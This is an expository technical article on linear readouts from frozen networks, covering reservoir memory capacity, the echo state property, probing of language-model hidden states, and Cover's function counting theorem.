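# Linear Readouts from Frozen Networks as a Test of What They Retain About Their Input

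## How a linear decoder is trained on frozen states

A linear readout, or linear probe, is a decoder that computes a weighted sum of a neural network's internal activations, plus a constant. Researchers train the readout while the network stays frozen, so the network's own weights (the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others) do not change. If the readout can then recover a fact about inputs that were not used to train it, such as which number the network received five steps ago or roughly how many words a sentence has, researchers take this as evidence that the network retained that fact.

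The procedure is nearly the same whether the frozen network is a large language model or an untrained network with random connections.

### Hidden states and trajectories

A network turns its input into an output by way of intermediate lists of numbers. Such a list, written as a vector, is a hidden state. A recurrent network has one hidden state and overwrites it each time a new piece of input arrives:

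x(t) = f(Wx(t−1) + Vu(t))

Here u(t) is the input at step t and x(t) is the hidden state, with one component for each unit. The matrix V holds the weights from the input to the units, and W holds the weights between units. The function f acts on each component separately. A common choice is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Since x(t) depends on x(t−1), which depends on u(t−1) and x(t−2), and so on, the current state can retain information about much earlier inputs.

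Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, described the state as an "echo" of the input history. This is accurate only if the input history determines the state, whatever state the network started in. Engineers usually ensure this by scaling down W until old signals fade. Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing*, use a slightly more general update, in which a fraction of the old state passes directly into the new one.

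The ordered sequence x(1), x(2), …, x(T) is the hidden-state trajectory for that input.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of its layers computes one vector for every token position, rather than overwriting a single state. A hidden state is therefore identified by its layer and position, as in the notation of *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026). A 32-layer model that processes 1,000 tokens computes 32,000 of these vectors. Attention moves information between positions by adding to each position's vector a weighted mix drawn from other positions. In models that generate text, a causal mask blocks attention to later positions, so the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses this property to define a trajectory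 token by token. Models that learn by filling in masked words have no causal mask, so any position's state may depend on the whole sentence.

A transformer's trajectory is usually the sequence of one layer's states across token positions. For instance, *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) records the final layer's state at each token while a model writes out its reasoning.

### From recorded states to a score

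With the weights frozen, the researcher runs a set of inputs through the network and records the states. If the network is recurrent, the researcher discards the earliest states because they still depend on the arbitrary starting point. In Jaeger's first worked example, a sine wave drove 100 randomly connected units for 300 steps. He dropped the first 100 states and fitted a readout to the remaining 200. The target was half the seventh power of the input, a curve quite unlike a sine wave, and the mean squared error on test data was about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Kleyko and colleagues usually drop 1,000 steps, fit on the next stretch and test on the last.

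The readout itself is

y = Ax + b

where y is the decoder's output, A a matrix of weights and b the constant. To fit it, put the recorded states side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the correct answers as the columns of a matrix Y. If one first subtracts its mean from every unit and every target, b drops out and only A remains to find. Ridge regression picks the A that minimises the squared error ‖Y − AX‖² plus a penalty λ‖A‖² on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives A(XXᵀ + λI) = YXᵀ, and so

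A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

YXᵀ measures how each target varies with each unit, and XXᵀ measures how the units vary with one another (ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and I is the identity matrix). The researcher chooses λ, a small positive number that guarantees the inverse exists even when two units carry the same signal. It also discourages solutions that use very large weights to amplify tiny differences between units. The calculation has one exact solution and does not change W or V.

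When the answer is a token, the decoder has to choose among classes, and the usual form is

p = softmax(Ax + b)

The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which yields one probability per token. Training then adjusts A and b to make the correct tokens as probable as possible. No formula gives the solution directly, but Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Kleyko and colleagues take a shortcut by coding each symbol as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, fitting the decoder by ridge regression, and choosing the symbol with the largest output.

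A language model's own last layer has the same form. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a token's score before the softmax is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row of weights. Unlike a decoder trained on frozen states, this layer is trained together with the network that produces the states it decodes. Anderson uses the model's frozen output layer as a strict diagnostic and a newly trained adapter for the headline accuracy. The frozen layer succeeds only if the information is already where that layer reads it, while a new decoder can learn to read it from anywhere in the state.

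The decoder has to be scored on inputs it did not train on, since a readout with enough weights can fit even random labels. The early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million features each, so Alain and Bengio fitted their probes to a random subset of the features. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers on 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and kept 25,000 for development and 25,000 for testing. All 200,000 came from the text used to train the sentence encoders, so the test sentences were held out from the classifiers, but the encoders may have been trained on them.

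### A delay line with three units

A case small enough to work by hand has three units in a row and lets f do nothing at all. At each step the first unit takes the present input, the second takes what the first held, and the third takes what the second held. The third unit's old content is lost. In the notation above, V is the column (1, 0, 0), W has a 1 in row two, column one and another in row three, column two, and every other entry is 0. The state is then

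x(t) = (u(t), u(t−1), u(t−2))

Starting empty and receiving 5, 2, 7 and 4, the network goes through these states:

| Step | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

A readout needs the weights A = (0, 0, 1) to recover the input from two steps back. At step 4, it correctly returns 2.

Ridge regression finds these weights from data. Suppose the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Over a long run of T steps, XXᵀ is close to T times the identity matrix and YXᵀ is close to (0, 0, T), so A is close to (0, 0, T/(T+λ)), which is the correct answer shrunk slightly. If the target is instead the input from three steps back, it is independent of everything in the state, so YXᵀ is close to zero and the readout outputs roughly zero for every state. No decoder could do better,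 because the state no longer contains any information about that input. The squared correlation between target and output is 1 for the present input and the two before it, and 0 for everything older. The sum of these values over all delays is the network's memory capacity, which is 3 here.

The inputs have to be random for this test to work. If the same three numbers repeated in order, u(t−3) would equal u(t), and the decoder could recover u(t−3) perfectly from the first unit even though that input had already left the network.

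Random networks lose information about their input more gradually. Jaeger (2002), in *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, drove 20 randomly connected units with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and trained four readouts to recall the input from 4, 8, 16 and 20 steps back. The mean squared errors on test data were 0.0000047, 0.00070, 0.040 and 0.12. An error or accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a decoder that always outputs zero. Here that decoder's error would be about 0.083, the variance of numbers drawn uniformly from that range. At 20 steps the trained readout did worse than this baseline, presumably because it had fitted chance patterns in its 200 training steps.

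### The last state or all of them

Each of these recall readouts receives only the present state. Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2002), in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*, call such a readout "memory-less" and note that any information it uses about past input must be in the current state. A final-state readout therefore tests retention, because it can recover an early input only if the network carried that input forward.

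A whole-trajectory readout receives the states of all time steps, joined into one long vector or averaged, and it may test something else. Join the four states in the table and the 5 turns up three times, although the network had lost it by step 4. One can go further and set W to zero, so that the network has no memory whatever and each state reflects only the input of that moment. The joined vector still contains every input, in order. It was the researcher's recording that kept them. (Averaging the states of this memoryless network would preserve the mean of the inputs and lose their order.)

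Whole-trajectory readouts are still useful for questions about a text as a whole, such as whether a concept came up anywhere in it. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a current version for language models. A small nonlinear network turns each token's state into a set of features, the probe keeps the highest value each feature has reached so far, and a linear layer scores the result. If a feature peaks at the tenth token, its peak value stays in the running maximum until the end, even if later states retain no trace of it. The probe can give one score at the end or a score at every position, and the paper compares how well the two predict how a model will behave.

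For a recurrent network, the choice between the readouts is fairly clear, since anything missing from x(t) is permanently lost to the network. A transformer keeps the states of all earlier positions for as long as the text fits in its window, and attention can draw on them at every later position. If a readout of the last position fails to recover the third token, the model may still have that token available in the states of position three. A readout of all positions is almost certain to succeed in the lower layers, because each position's state starts out as a vector for that position's own token. Success from the last position alone is more informative, because it shows that attention moved information about the token there. A claim that a transformer "retained" something is therefore incomplete without the positions and the layer.

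### What "retained" can mean

The word also covers claims of different strengths. The weakest is that the information is present, meaning that some decoder, however complicated, could work out the fact from the state. A stronger claim is that the fact is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the state's values is enough. A third claim, stronger still or at least different, is that the network uses the information to compute its own output.

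Alain and Bengio show that a layer can contain far more information about the input than a linear probe can decode. Information about the input can only stay constant or shrink from one layer to the next, a result known as the data processing inequality. Yet when they fitted linear probes to ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the error in naming the object fell from 94% at the first block they probed to 31% at the last. The later layers held no more information than the early ones, but in a form that a linear probe could use more easily. The paper compares this to seeing a picture of a lion rather than a printout of the raw bytes of an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would alert a person to the danger.

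A state can contain a fact that no linear readout can recover. Suppose one unit holds s, a random choice of +1 or −1, and another holds u times s, where u is the input, also +1 or −1. Multiplying the two units gives u exactly, but no weighted sum of them does better than chance. Something similar can happen in training. Saurez and colleagues gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage for an arithmetic task, and that stage reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20%.

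A decoder's score does not show whether a network uses the information that the decoder recovers. If the delay line has a fixed output that reads only the first unit, the input from two steps back can still be decoded perfectly from the state, but the output would be the same without it. The question of use hardly arises for a reservoir, a fixed recurrent network or physical system that serves only to respond to input, because only the researcher's decoder reads its state. For a trained model, it may be the most important question, and answering it requires intervening on the state.

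Hidden states change with the input, but they also depend on the frozen network's weights, which are the same for every input. A readout can therefore recover information that the input did not contain. If the input to a language model is "the capital of France", a readout may well recover "Paris" from the hidden states. That answer comes from the model's weights, so the score in this case reflects what the model learned in training.

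The decoder's weights can store information that the frozen states lack. Adi and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which is the same for any word order. They then trained a classifier to predict which of two words in the sentence came first, given the average and the two words. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest that some English words tend to come before others, and that the classifier could have learned this from its training sentences.

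Random input symbols have no such regularities to learn, and for some networks the decoder needs no training. Kleyko and colleagues describe a readout for the symbol from d steps ago, A = VᵀW⁻ᵈ, which undoes d passes through W and matches the result against the input weights. It is less accurate than a fitted readout unless the traces of different inputs are orthogonal, but whatever it recovers must have been in the state. There is no such formula for trained language models. *Learning to Read Out* studies their output layers, using probes and swapped readouts to separate what the states contribute from what the readout contributes.

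### Two origins

The older line of work began in neuroscience with Buonomano and Merzenich (1995), *Temporal Information Transformed into a Spatial Code by a Neural Network*. They simulated 400 spiking units with connections loosely modelled on the cortex and sent in two identical pulses between 80 and 280 milliseconds apart. The first pulse set off slow changes in the synapses, so the network's state when the second arrived depended on the interval between them. Only the connections to five output units were trained, and each unit came to respond to its own interval. Buonomano and Merzenich state explicitly that they used the output layer to test whether the network's activity could tell the intervals apart, not to model the brain. When they replaced the slow changes with a constant step, the outputs could no longer distinguish any of the intervals.

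Jaeger arrived at a similar design as an engineer. Training a whole recurrent network was slow and difficult, and fixing everything except the output weights reduced the problem to linear regression. Maass and colleagues, who were again interested in cortex, compared the circuit to a liquid whose ripples at any moment reflect the pebbles that fell in earlier. They trained several readouts on one trajectory to perform different tasks. These readouts were populations of spiking neurons, so they were not strictly linear. By 2007 the name "reservoir computing" covered both approaches, according to the history in *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025).

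The other line of work began as an attempt to see inside deep networks. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing the model. They also tried them on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and found that its random layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Adi and colleagues asked whether sentence vectors encode length, word content and word order. They assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it, or not in a useful way. The 70% result puts in doubt the converse, that success proves encoding. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, extended the approach to ten linguistic properties and to three encoders trained in eight ways. They argued that the usual benchmark tasks were too complex to reveal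 what information a sentence vector contains.

### Competing readings of the score

Work on reservoir computing supports the most direct interpretation of the score, that it measures the network's memory. Jaeger concludes in his tutorial that when a readout recalls an old input, the present state "retains extractable information about previous inputs", and memory capacity measures how much. Critics of probing reply that a good score may owe more to the decoder, the labels or regularities in the input. They use control tasks with arbitrary labels to estimate how much a decoder can learn without relying on the structure of the states. Another objection is that the score is too low, because networks also store information in nonlinear forms that a weighted sum cannot recover.

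Each of these readings can be right for a different experiment. A decoder that fills in a missing word can do fairly well using common patterns in English, but one that must identify a random digit from ten steps earlier can rely only on the state.

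## The case that the decoder's score measures the network's memory

Suppose a fixed recurrent network receives a stream of independent random numbers, and a linear readout of its present state is trained to reproduce the number that arrived ten steps ago. The readout has no memory, and the present input contains no information about the earlier number. If the readout recovers that number on new data, the network must have retained it. This is the reservoir-computing argument for treating the decoder's score as a measurement of the network, and it is very hard to fault for this experiment.

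The readout's linearity matters as well as its lack of memory. Suppose the target is the product of two past inputs. A decoder that can multiply might read both inputs from the state and multiply them, so its score would not show how much of the computation the network had done. A weighted sum cannot multiply its terms, so if a linear readout returns the product, the network computed it.

Engineers still rely on this reasoning. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026), for example, feeds its reservoirs independent random numbers, trains one ridge-regression readout for each delay, and adds up the squared correlations over 30 delays.

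### Forgetting the starting state

The argument assumes that the network has the echo state property, meaning that its input history alone determines its state. A network has this property if two copies that start in different states and receive the same input always converge to the same state. Manjunath and Jaeger, in *Echo State Property Linked to an Input*, describe such a network as becoming entrained by its input.

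In a linear network the property is easy to check. Subtract one copy's update from the other's and the input cancels, so after t steps the difference between the copies is Wᵗ times the initial difference. This shrinks to zero from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The state is then a weighted sum of past inputs and nothing more:

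x(t) = Vu(t) + WVu(t−1) + W²Vu(t−2) + …

For tanh units, the slope never exceeds 1, so two copies must converge if W shrinks the length of every vector by at least some fixed fraction. This condition is sufficient but stricter than a spectral radius below 1. In *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, Jaeger recommends drawing W at random and rescaling it to a spectral radius below 1, usually between 0.7 and 0.98. He reports that networks built this way had always turned out to have the property, though he had no proof that they must. Strong inputs also make the copies converge faster, because they push the units onto the flat ends of the tanh curve.

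Wang, He and Jin (2026) point out in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* that forgetting the starting state is different from forgetting the input. The echo state property concerns two starting states given the same input sequence, whereas memory concerns whether the states reached from two different input sequences can still be told apart. Fading memory links the two. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) defines it as the property that inputs that are close in the recent past produce close outputs, however much they differed long ago. A recall test measures how quickly old inputs stop mattering, which this definition leaves open.

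The argument does not strictly require the echo state property. Wang and colleagues construct a network with two units. One keeps a decaying average of its past inputs, and the other ignores the input and settles at zero or at a positive value, depending on where it started. The network's full state therefore always depends on where it started, but a linear readout that gives the second unit no weight still returns a function of the input history alone. Its score is as good a measure of memory as it would be in a network with the echo state property.

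### The memory function of a single unit

The memory function turns recall at each delay k into a number between 0 and 1:

m(k) = 1 − min E[(u(t−k) − wᵀx(t))²] / Var(u)

Here E is an average over time, and the minimum is over all readout weights w. Inputs and states have mean zero, so the readout needs no constant term. The fraction compares the best readout's squared error with that of a decoder that always outputs the mean input. m(k) is 1 when recall is perfect and 0 when the state is of no use to a linear readout. For the best readout, m(k) equals the squared correlation between its output and the old input, so the sum of m(k) over all delays is the memory capacity, the same quantity calculated earlier for the delay line.

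Writing pₖ for the average of u(t−k)x(t), and C for the average of x(t)x(t)ᵀ, gives a formula that needs no search over w:

m(k) = pₖᵀC⁻¹pₖ / Var(u)

One linear unit is enough to show how this behaves. Let the unit multiply its old value by a, with |a| below 1, and add the new input:

x(t) = a·x(t−1) + u(t) = u(t) + a·u(t−1) + a²·u(t−2) + …

The unit therefore holds all past inputs at once, added together, with older inputs scaled down further. If the inputs are independent with variance σ², their variances add, and Var(x) = σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − a²). Only one term of the sum contains u(t−k), so the covariance between that input and the state is aᵏσ². The squared correlation is then

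m(k) = (aᵏσ²)² / (σ² · σ²/(1 − a²)) = (1 − a²)a²ᵏ

and since the powers a²ᵏ add up to 1/(1 − a²), the memory capacity is 1 whatever the value of a.

| a | m(0) | m(1) | m(10) | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.0000007 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 1 |

With a = 0, the unit recalls the present input perfectly and nothing else. With a = 0.99, it retains traces of hundreds of inputs, but no readout could reconstruct any of them with useful accuracy. A unit with a capacity of 1 may therefore recall one input exactly or none of them well.

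Jaeger starts the sum at a delay of one step, while *Memory of Recurrent Networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2024) includes the present input. For the unit with a = 0.9, leaving out m(0) lowers the total from 1 to 0.81. But Jaeger's usual readout also receives the present input directly, so it can subtract u(t) from x(t), which leaves 0.9·x(t−1), and the scores for earlier inputs then sum to 1 again. The two conventions therefore give the same total here, but a paper that starts at one step and gives its readout only the state will report a lower one.

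### Why N units cannot exceed N

Jaeger proved that for independent inputs, a network with N units has a memory capacity of at most N. The bound holds because each unit's limited variance is divided among past inputs.

We can replace the N units with N weighted sums of them, chosen so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. A linear readout can produce the same outputs from these new signals as from the original units. Because the signals are uncorrelated, m(k) is the sum of their squared correlations with u(t−k). The inputs are also uncorrelated with one another, so each of a signal's squared correlations is the fraction of its variance explained by one input, and these fractions sum to at most 1 over all delays. Each signal therefore contributes at most 1 to the sum of m(k) over all k, so that sum is at most N.

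By the same reasoning, a network falls short of N when some of the variance in its state is not a weighted sum of past inputs, either because the network has transformed the inputs nonlinearly or because of noise. Units that only repeat what others hold also lower the total. Physical devices can come close to the limit. *Matching of signal, noise and hardware timescales for filtering and forecasting* (2026) reports a reservoir with four output currents and a measured capacity of about 4 over short windows of data. The paper takes this as a sign that the device is nearly linear in that range.

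Jaeger's 20-unit tanh network shows the effect of nonlinearity. Its test errors, divided by the input variance, correspond to an m(k) of about 0.52 at a delay of 16 steps and to no recall at 20. Jaeger then repeated the experiment with the input weights cut from ±0.1 to ±0.001. Recall at 16 steps became almost perfect, and m(20) rose to about 0.92. The recurrent weights were the same in both runs, but the weaker input kept the units near zero, where tanh is almost linear.

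### Memory and computation share a budget

When tanh distorts the signal, the variance that linear memory loses goes into nonlinear functions of the input. For a small signal s, tanh(s) is roughly s − s³/3. If s is a sum of past inputs, its cube contains products such as u(t−1)²u(t−4), and part of each unit's variance comes from these products.

The information processing capacity also counts these functions. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (Guan, Kubota and colleagues, 2025) credits this measure to a 2012 paper by Dambre and colleagues. The researcher chooses a large set of target functions of the past inputs, uncorrelated with one another, and scores a linear readout on each target in the same way as before. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* builds the targets from Legendre polynomials, which are uncorrelated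 for such inputs. The first is u and the second is (3u² − 1)/2. Applying them to inputs at different delays and multiplying the results gives targets such as u(t−1)u(t−4). The targets of degree one are the past inputs, and *OpenPRC* (2026) notes that the sum of the scores on these targets is the ordinary memory capacity.

The bound still holds, because the argument for it required only that the targets be uncorrelated. The total score of N units over all functions of the past is therefore at most N. It is exactly N if the set of targets is complete, the units are not redundant, and the state depends only on past input. Any capacity used for products and powers then reduces the capacity left for plain recall by the same amount. Engineers call this the trade-off between memory and nonlinearity.

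A nonlinear network with low memory capacity may still retain past inputs in its state, in a transformed form that the readout can recover. But the total capacity is N for nearly every noiseless network, so only the way it is divided among the targets can show which of two networks is better.

### The objection from within the field

Ballarin and colleagues raise the same problem for plain memory capacity. In a linear network, the input from j steps ago enters the state along the direction WʲV. Put the first N of these directions side by side,

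V, WV, W²V, …, Wᴺ⁻¹V

and the result is the controllability matrix, which control engineers use to determine which states an input can reach. A linear network's memory capacity equals the rank of this matrix, the number of its columns that are independent of one another. Ballarin and colleagues credit the theorem to a 2020 paper by Gonon and colleagues. For weights drawn at random from any ordinary continuous distribution, the rank is N with probability one. Nearly every random linear network with N units therefore has the same capacity, so the measure is useless for choosing between them.

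Yet many published papers report lower values, and some recommend particular network designs for raising them. Gallicchio, for example, argued in 2020 that sparse connections maximise memory. Ballarin and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to numerical error. Two linear units that multiply their old values by 0.90 and 0.89 show how this error arises. In theory their joint capacity is 2. But when the same input drives both, their correlation is about 0.999, so the second unit adds only its tiny difference from the first. A readout has to amplify that difference greatly, which also amplifies any rounding error. In a large network the directions WʲV become nearly parallel in the same way, and the inverse of C becomes unreliable. Jaeger encountered the problem in 2002, when he measured a capacity of about 120 in a linear network of 400 units and blamed rounding.

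To avoid these errors, Ballarin and colleagues replace the crowded directions with an orthogonal basis for the space those directions span. The resulting curves agree with the theory.

In their second paper, *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) consider units that are exactly linear for small signals and stick at −1 or 1 for large ones. The input at each step is +σ or −σ with equal probability. If σ is small enough, no unit leaves its linear range, and the capacity is at its maximum, N. Raising σ far enough, with the same weights, lets the present input alone decide whether each unit sits at −1 or 1. The network then has only two possible states, one for each sign of the input, and its capacity is at its minimum, 1. In simulations, the capacity of every type of network eventually dropped to 1 as the input grew. They conclude that memory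 capacity, as currently defined, "has no practical value".

That conclusion goes further than the proof. Jaeger's tutorial had already shown that weaker inputs improve recall, and the new result is that input scale alone can move a random network from one end of the range to the other. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single number to describe an architecture, but it does not undermine the original inference from the score to the network's memory. When the large input pins every unit, the network loses all earlier inputs, and the score of 1 correctly reflects that loss. Ballarin and colleagues rely on this link between score and state throughout both papers, and discredit only the use of the total to rank networks.

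### What the whole curve shows

Two of Jaeger's 400-unit networks had nearly the same total capacity but spread it differently across delays, which the total doesn't show. The first had an almost unitary weight matrix, which rotates the state with almost no change in its length, and its capacity was close to 400. Jaeger then scaled the same matrix to a spectral radius of 0.999. The capacity was again close to 400, but m(k) started at only about 0.5 and its tail extended far beyond 400 steps. The first network is therefore better for recovering the last few inputs exactly, while the second is better for recovering partial information about an input from 600 steps ago. Jaeger also proved that recall in a linear network never improves as the delay grows.

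Guan and colleagues use the curve to study state space models, a family of sequence models built from linear recurrent layers. Because the total cannot exceed N, a model that retains inputs for longer must retain them less accurately. They compared five ways of setting the initial recurrent weights with N = 32. Two of these, which earlier researchers had designed for long memory, did retain inputs for longer. The totals also differed, but given the rank theorem, this is probably a numerical effect. Guan and colleagues note that the sums fail to reach N numerically.

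Guan and colleagues find that the curve also affects training. If m(k) is zero for some old input, the gradient that adjusts the output weights contains no information about that input. They therefore recommend initializing the network with the longest possible memory, even if that memory is faint. In their experiments, keeping the recurrent weights fixed at these initial values worked as well as or better than training them, and learning converged faster.

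### Noise and finite data

A memory that depends on the twelfth decimal place of a state exists mathematically, but hardly any device could use it. Adding noise to the network is one way to test how much of the curve is robust. Without noise, a random linear network and an almost unitary one have the same total capacity in theory. In Jaeger's 400-unit experiments, a small amount of noise sharply reduced the random network's capacity and had less effect on the almost unitary network's.

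Haruna and Nakajima (2026), in *Memory Uncertainty Relation and Harmonic Memory in Random Recurrent Networks*, study this more systematically. They add independent noise of variance β to every unit at each step. For a very large linear network whose W is √α times a random orthogonal matrix (one that preserves length), an earlier result gives

m(k) = αᵏ / (αᵏ + β/(1 − α))

when the input has variance 1. The term αᵏ is what remains of the signal after k steps, and β/(1 − α) is the noise that has accumulated. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.01, recall falls to one half after about 22 steps, and summing the formula gives a capacity of about 23. Haruna and Nakajima found that the formula fits networks of 1,600 units well, and without noise those networks would have a capacity of 1,600. Cutting the noise to a tenth raises the figure only to about 44. (The noise is stronger than it sounds. The input is spread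 over all 1,600 units, so at a typical unit the noise outweighs the new input.)

Their own result is a lower bound on recall. The vector pₖ gives the direction in which the state stores the input from k steps ago. Let f(k) be the variance of the state along that direction, divided by the squared length of pₖ. Then

m(k)·f(k) ≥ 1

which they call the memory uncertainty relation. It means that recall can be poor only if the state fluctuates a great deal along the direction where the old input lies. The lower bound 1/f(k) is also the score of an actual readout, one that uses pₖ, suitably scaled, as its weights. Haruna and Nakajima call this score the harmonic memory. It avoids inverting C, the step that caused most of the trouble in the linear case. For random orthogonal networks the bound becomes exact as N grows, but for networks with independent Gaussian weights and noise a gap seems to remain.

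Noise can also raise a score while reducing the information in the state. Haruna and Nakajima tried a readout that ignores every direction in which the state varies less than a set threshold. As they increased the noise from zero, the memory capacity measured this way first rose and then fell. The noise added no information about the input, and a readout free to use all directions would have done steadily worse. But the noise pushed more directions over the threshold, and some of them held traces of old inputs that the readout had previously ignored. Haruna and Nakajima argue that the effect is more than an artefact, because its size depends on how a network's fluctuations are arranged.

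Short recordings also inflate scores. When a readout of N units is fitted to T time steps, chance alone produces an m(k) of about N/T at delays where the true value is zero. With 800 units and 10,000 steps, that is 0.08 per delay, which would add 80 to the measured capacity over 1,000 such delays. Scoring the readout on fresh data removes this bias.

Haruna and Nakajima also answer Ballarin and colleagues. They write that they study recall at each delay as well as the total, because the full curve carries richer information, and that they also examine how noise changes that curve, which Ballarin and colleagues do not. They see an advantage in the score's dependence on input scale. The builder of a physical reservoir often cannot alter the device but can adjust the input's strength, and a score that responds to the input helps to find a good setting. This seems right, provided that anyone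 comparing two networks uses the same inputs, input scale, penalty λ, range of delays and length of recording for both. The comparison then shows which network retains more of that input at that scale, though the result may well differ at another.

### When the inputs are correlated

The argument so far assumes independent inputs, but inputs in real sequences are rarely independent. If inputs k steps apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, a readout of a unit whose state is just the present input scores m(k) = ρ²ᵏ for the input k steps ago, even though the unit has no memory. With ρ = 0.9, the score for the input five steps ago is 0.35, and the memory capacity is about 5.3, although the bound for one unit is 1. The scores for past inputs come entirely from their correlation with the present input. The bound fails because correlated inputs overlap, so the capacity counts the same share of variance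 several times.

Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that temporal correlations in the input also affect how much memory a network acquires in training. The recurrent weights in their networks are trained, unlike those of a reservoir. Along each independent direction of the task, a single number b determines how much of the old state carries over to the next step. They solve the learning dynamics exactly and find that b grows above zero only if the task needs more information about the previous input than the present input already provides through correlation.

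In the main example, the target depends on each earlier input 0.6 times as strongly as on the one after it. With independent inputs, b settles at 0.6. At an input correlation of 0.3 it settles at 0.41, and at 0.6 it returns to zero. At 0.9 it ends at −0.5, so the network subtracts part of the past input from the present input and responds to changes. The predicted threshold also held on nineteen real series, including financial, weather and brain data.

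This can mislead anyone who later freezes such a network and probes it. A network trained on strongly correlated data may have little memory, because the training task required little. A readout tested on the same kind of data would still recover recent inputs quite well, because the present input resembles them. Testing the frozen network on independent inputs would remove that resemblance and show how much memory the network has.

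### Frozen memory in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues tested frozen recurrent networks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They used tasks where the agent cannot observe everything it needs at once and must rely on memory. They compared a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has gates that control how much of the old state to replace, with a linear recurrent unit (LRU), which uses a linear update much like that of the single unit above, but with complex numbers in place of a.

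In the simplest task, the agent sees one bit at the first step, then a run of zeros, and must name that bit at the end. The table gives the longest delay at which each agent succeeded every time.

| Recurrent network | Trained | Frozen at random weights |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | 512 steps | 256 steps |
| GRU | 128 steps | 128 steps |

The decoder in these agents was a nonlinear network of several layers rather than a linear readout, and Wang and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear "mixer" after each frozen recurrent unit. Neither the decoder nor the mixers store anything from one step to the next, so the bit must still have passed through the frozen states. The part of the reservoir argument that relies on a memoryless decoder therefore applies, but the part that relies on linearity does not. Where recurrent layers are stacked, a trained mixer also changes what the next frozen layer receives.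 On a broader set of 18 tasks, training the mixers raised the frozen LRU's average return from 0.392 to 0.464, compared with 0.458 for the fully trained LRU.

A delay of 256 steps is also not comparable to a value of m(256), because the input is silent after the first step and nothing interferes with the bit. A single linear unit with a = 0.9 would still hold about two trillionths of the bit after 256 steps, and in exact arithmetic the sign of that remnant is enough to answer correctly every time. If random numbers had kept arriving, the same unit's m(256) would be less than 10⁻²³.

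## The case that the score reflects the decoder, the labels or the input

When a readout recovers an independent random number, it can only have got the answer from the hidden state. In most probing experiments on language models, the score can have other explanations. A decoder that identifies the part of speech of each word in a newspaper sentence may have learned the tags from its own training examples, or the word alone may nearly determine the tag. The decoder might score just as well on an untrained network. It might also be using some other property that usually accompanies the tag. All of these happen, and each needs its own control experiment.

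### How much a linear classifier can fit on its own

Suppose a researcher records N hidden states with d components each and labels every state by tossing a coin. The labels have nothing to do with the states, yet a linear classifier can often get all of them right. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how often. His classifier answers "yes" on one side of a hyperplane through the origin and "no" on the other. He assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, the number that some hyperplane separates is then

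C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version. Take a labelling of N points that a hyperplane can separate. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in two ways, and

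C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

Repeating this step produces the sum above. For four points in a plane it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings, or exactly half. The answer is one half whenever N = 2d, because the sum then covers the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. Up to N = d, every labelling is separable. In spaces of many dimensions the change around 2d is abrupt: a classifier can nearly always fit slightly fewer than 2d random labels and almost never slightly more. (The constant term in a readout counts as one extra dimension.)

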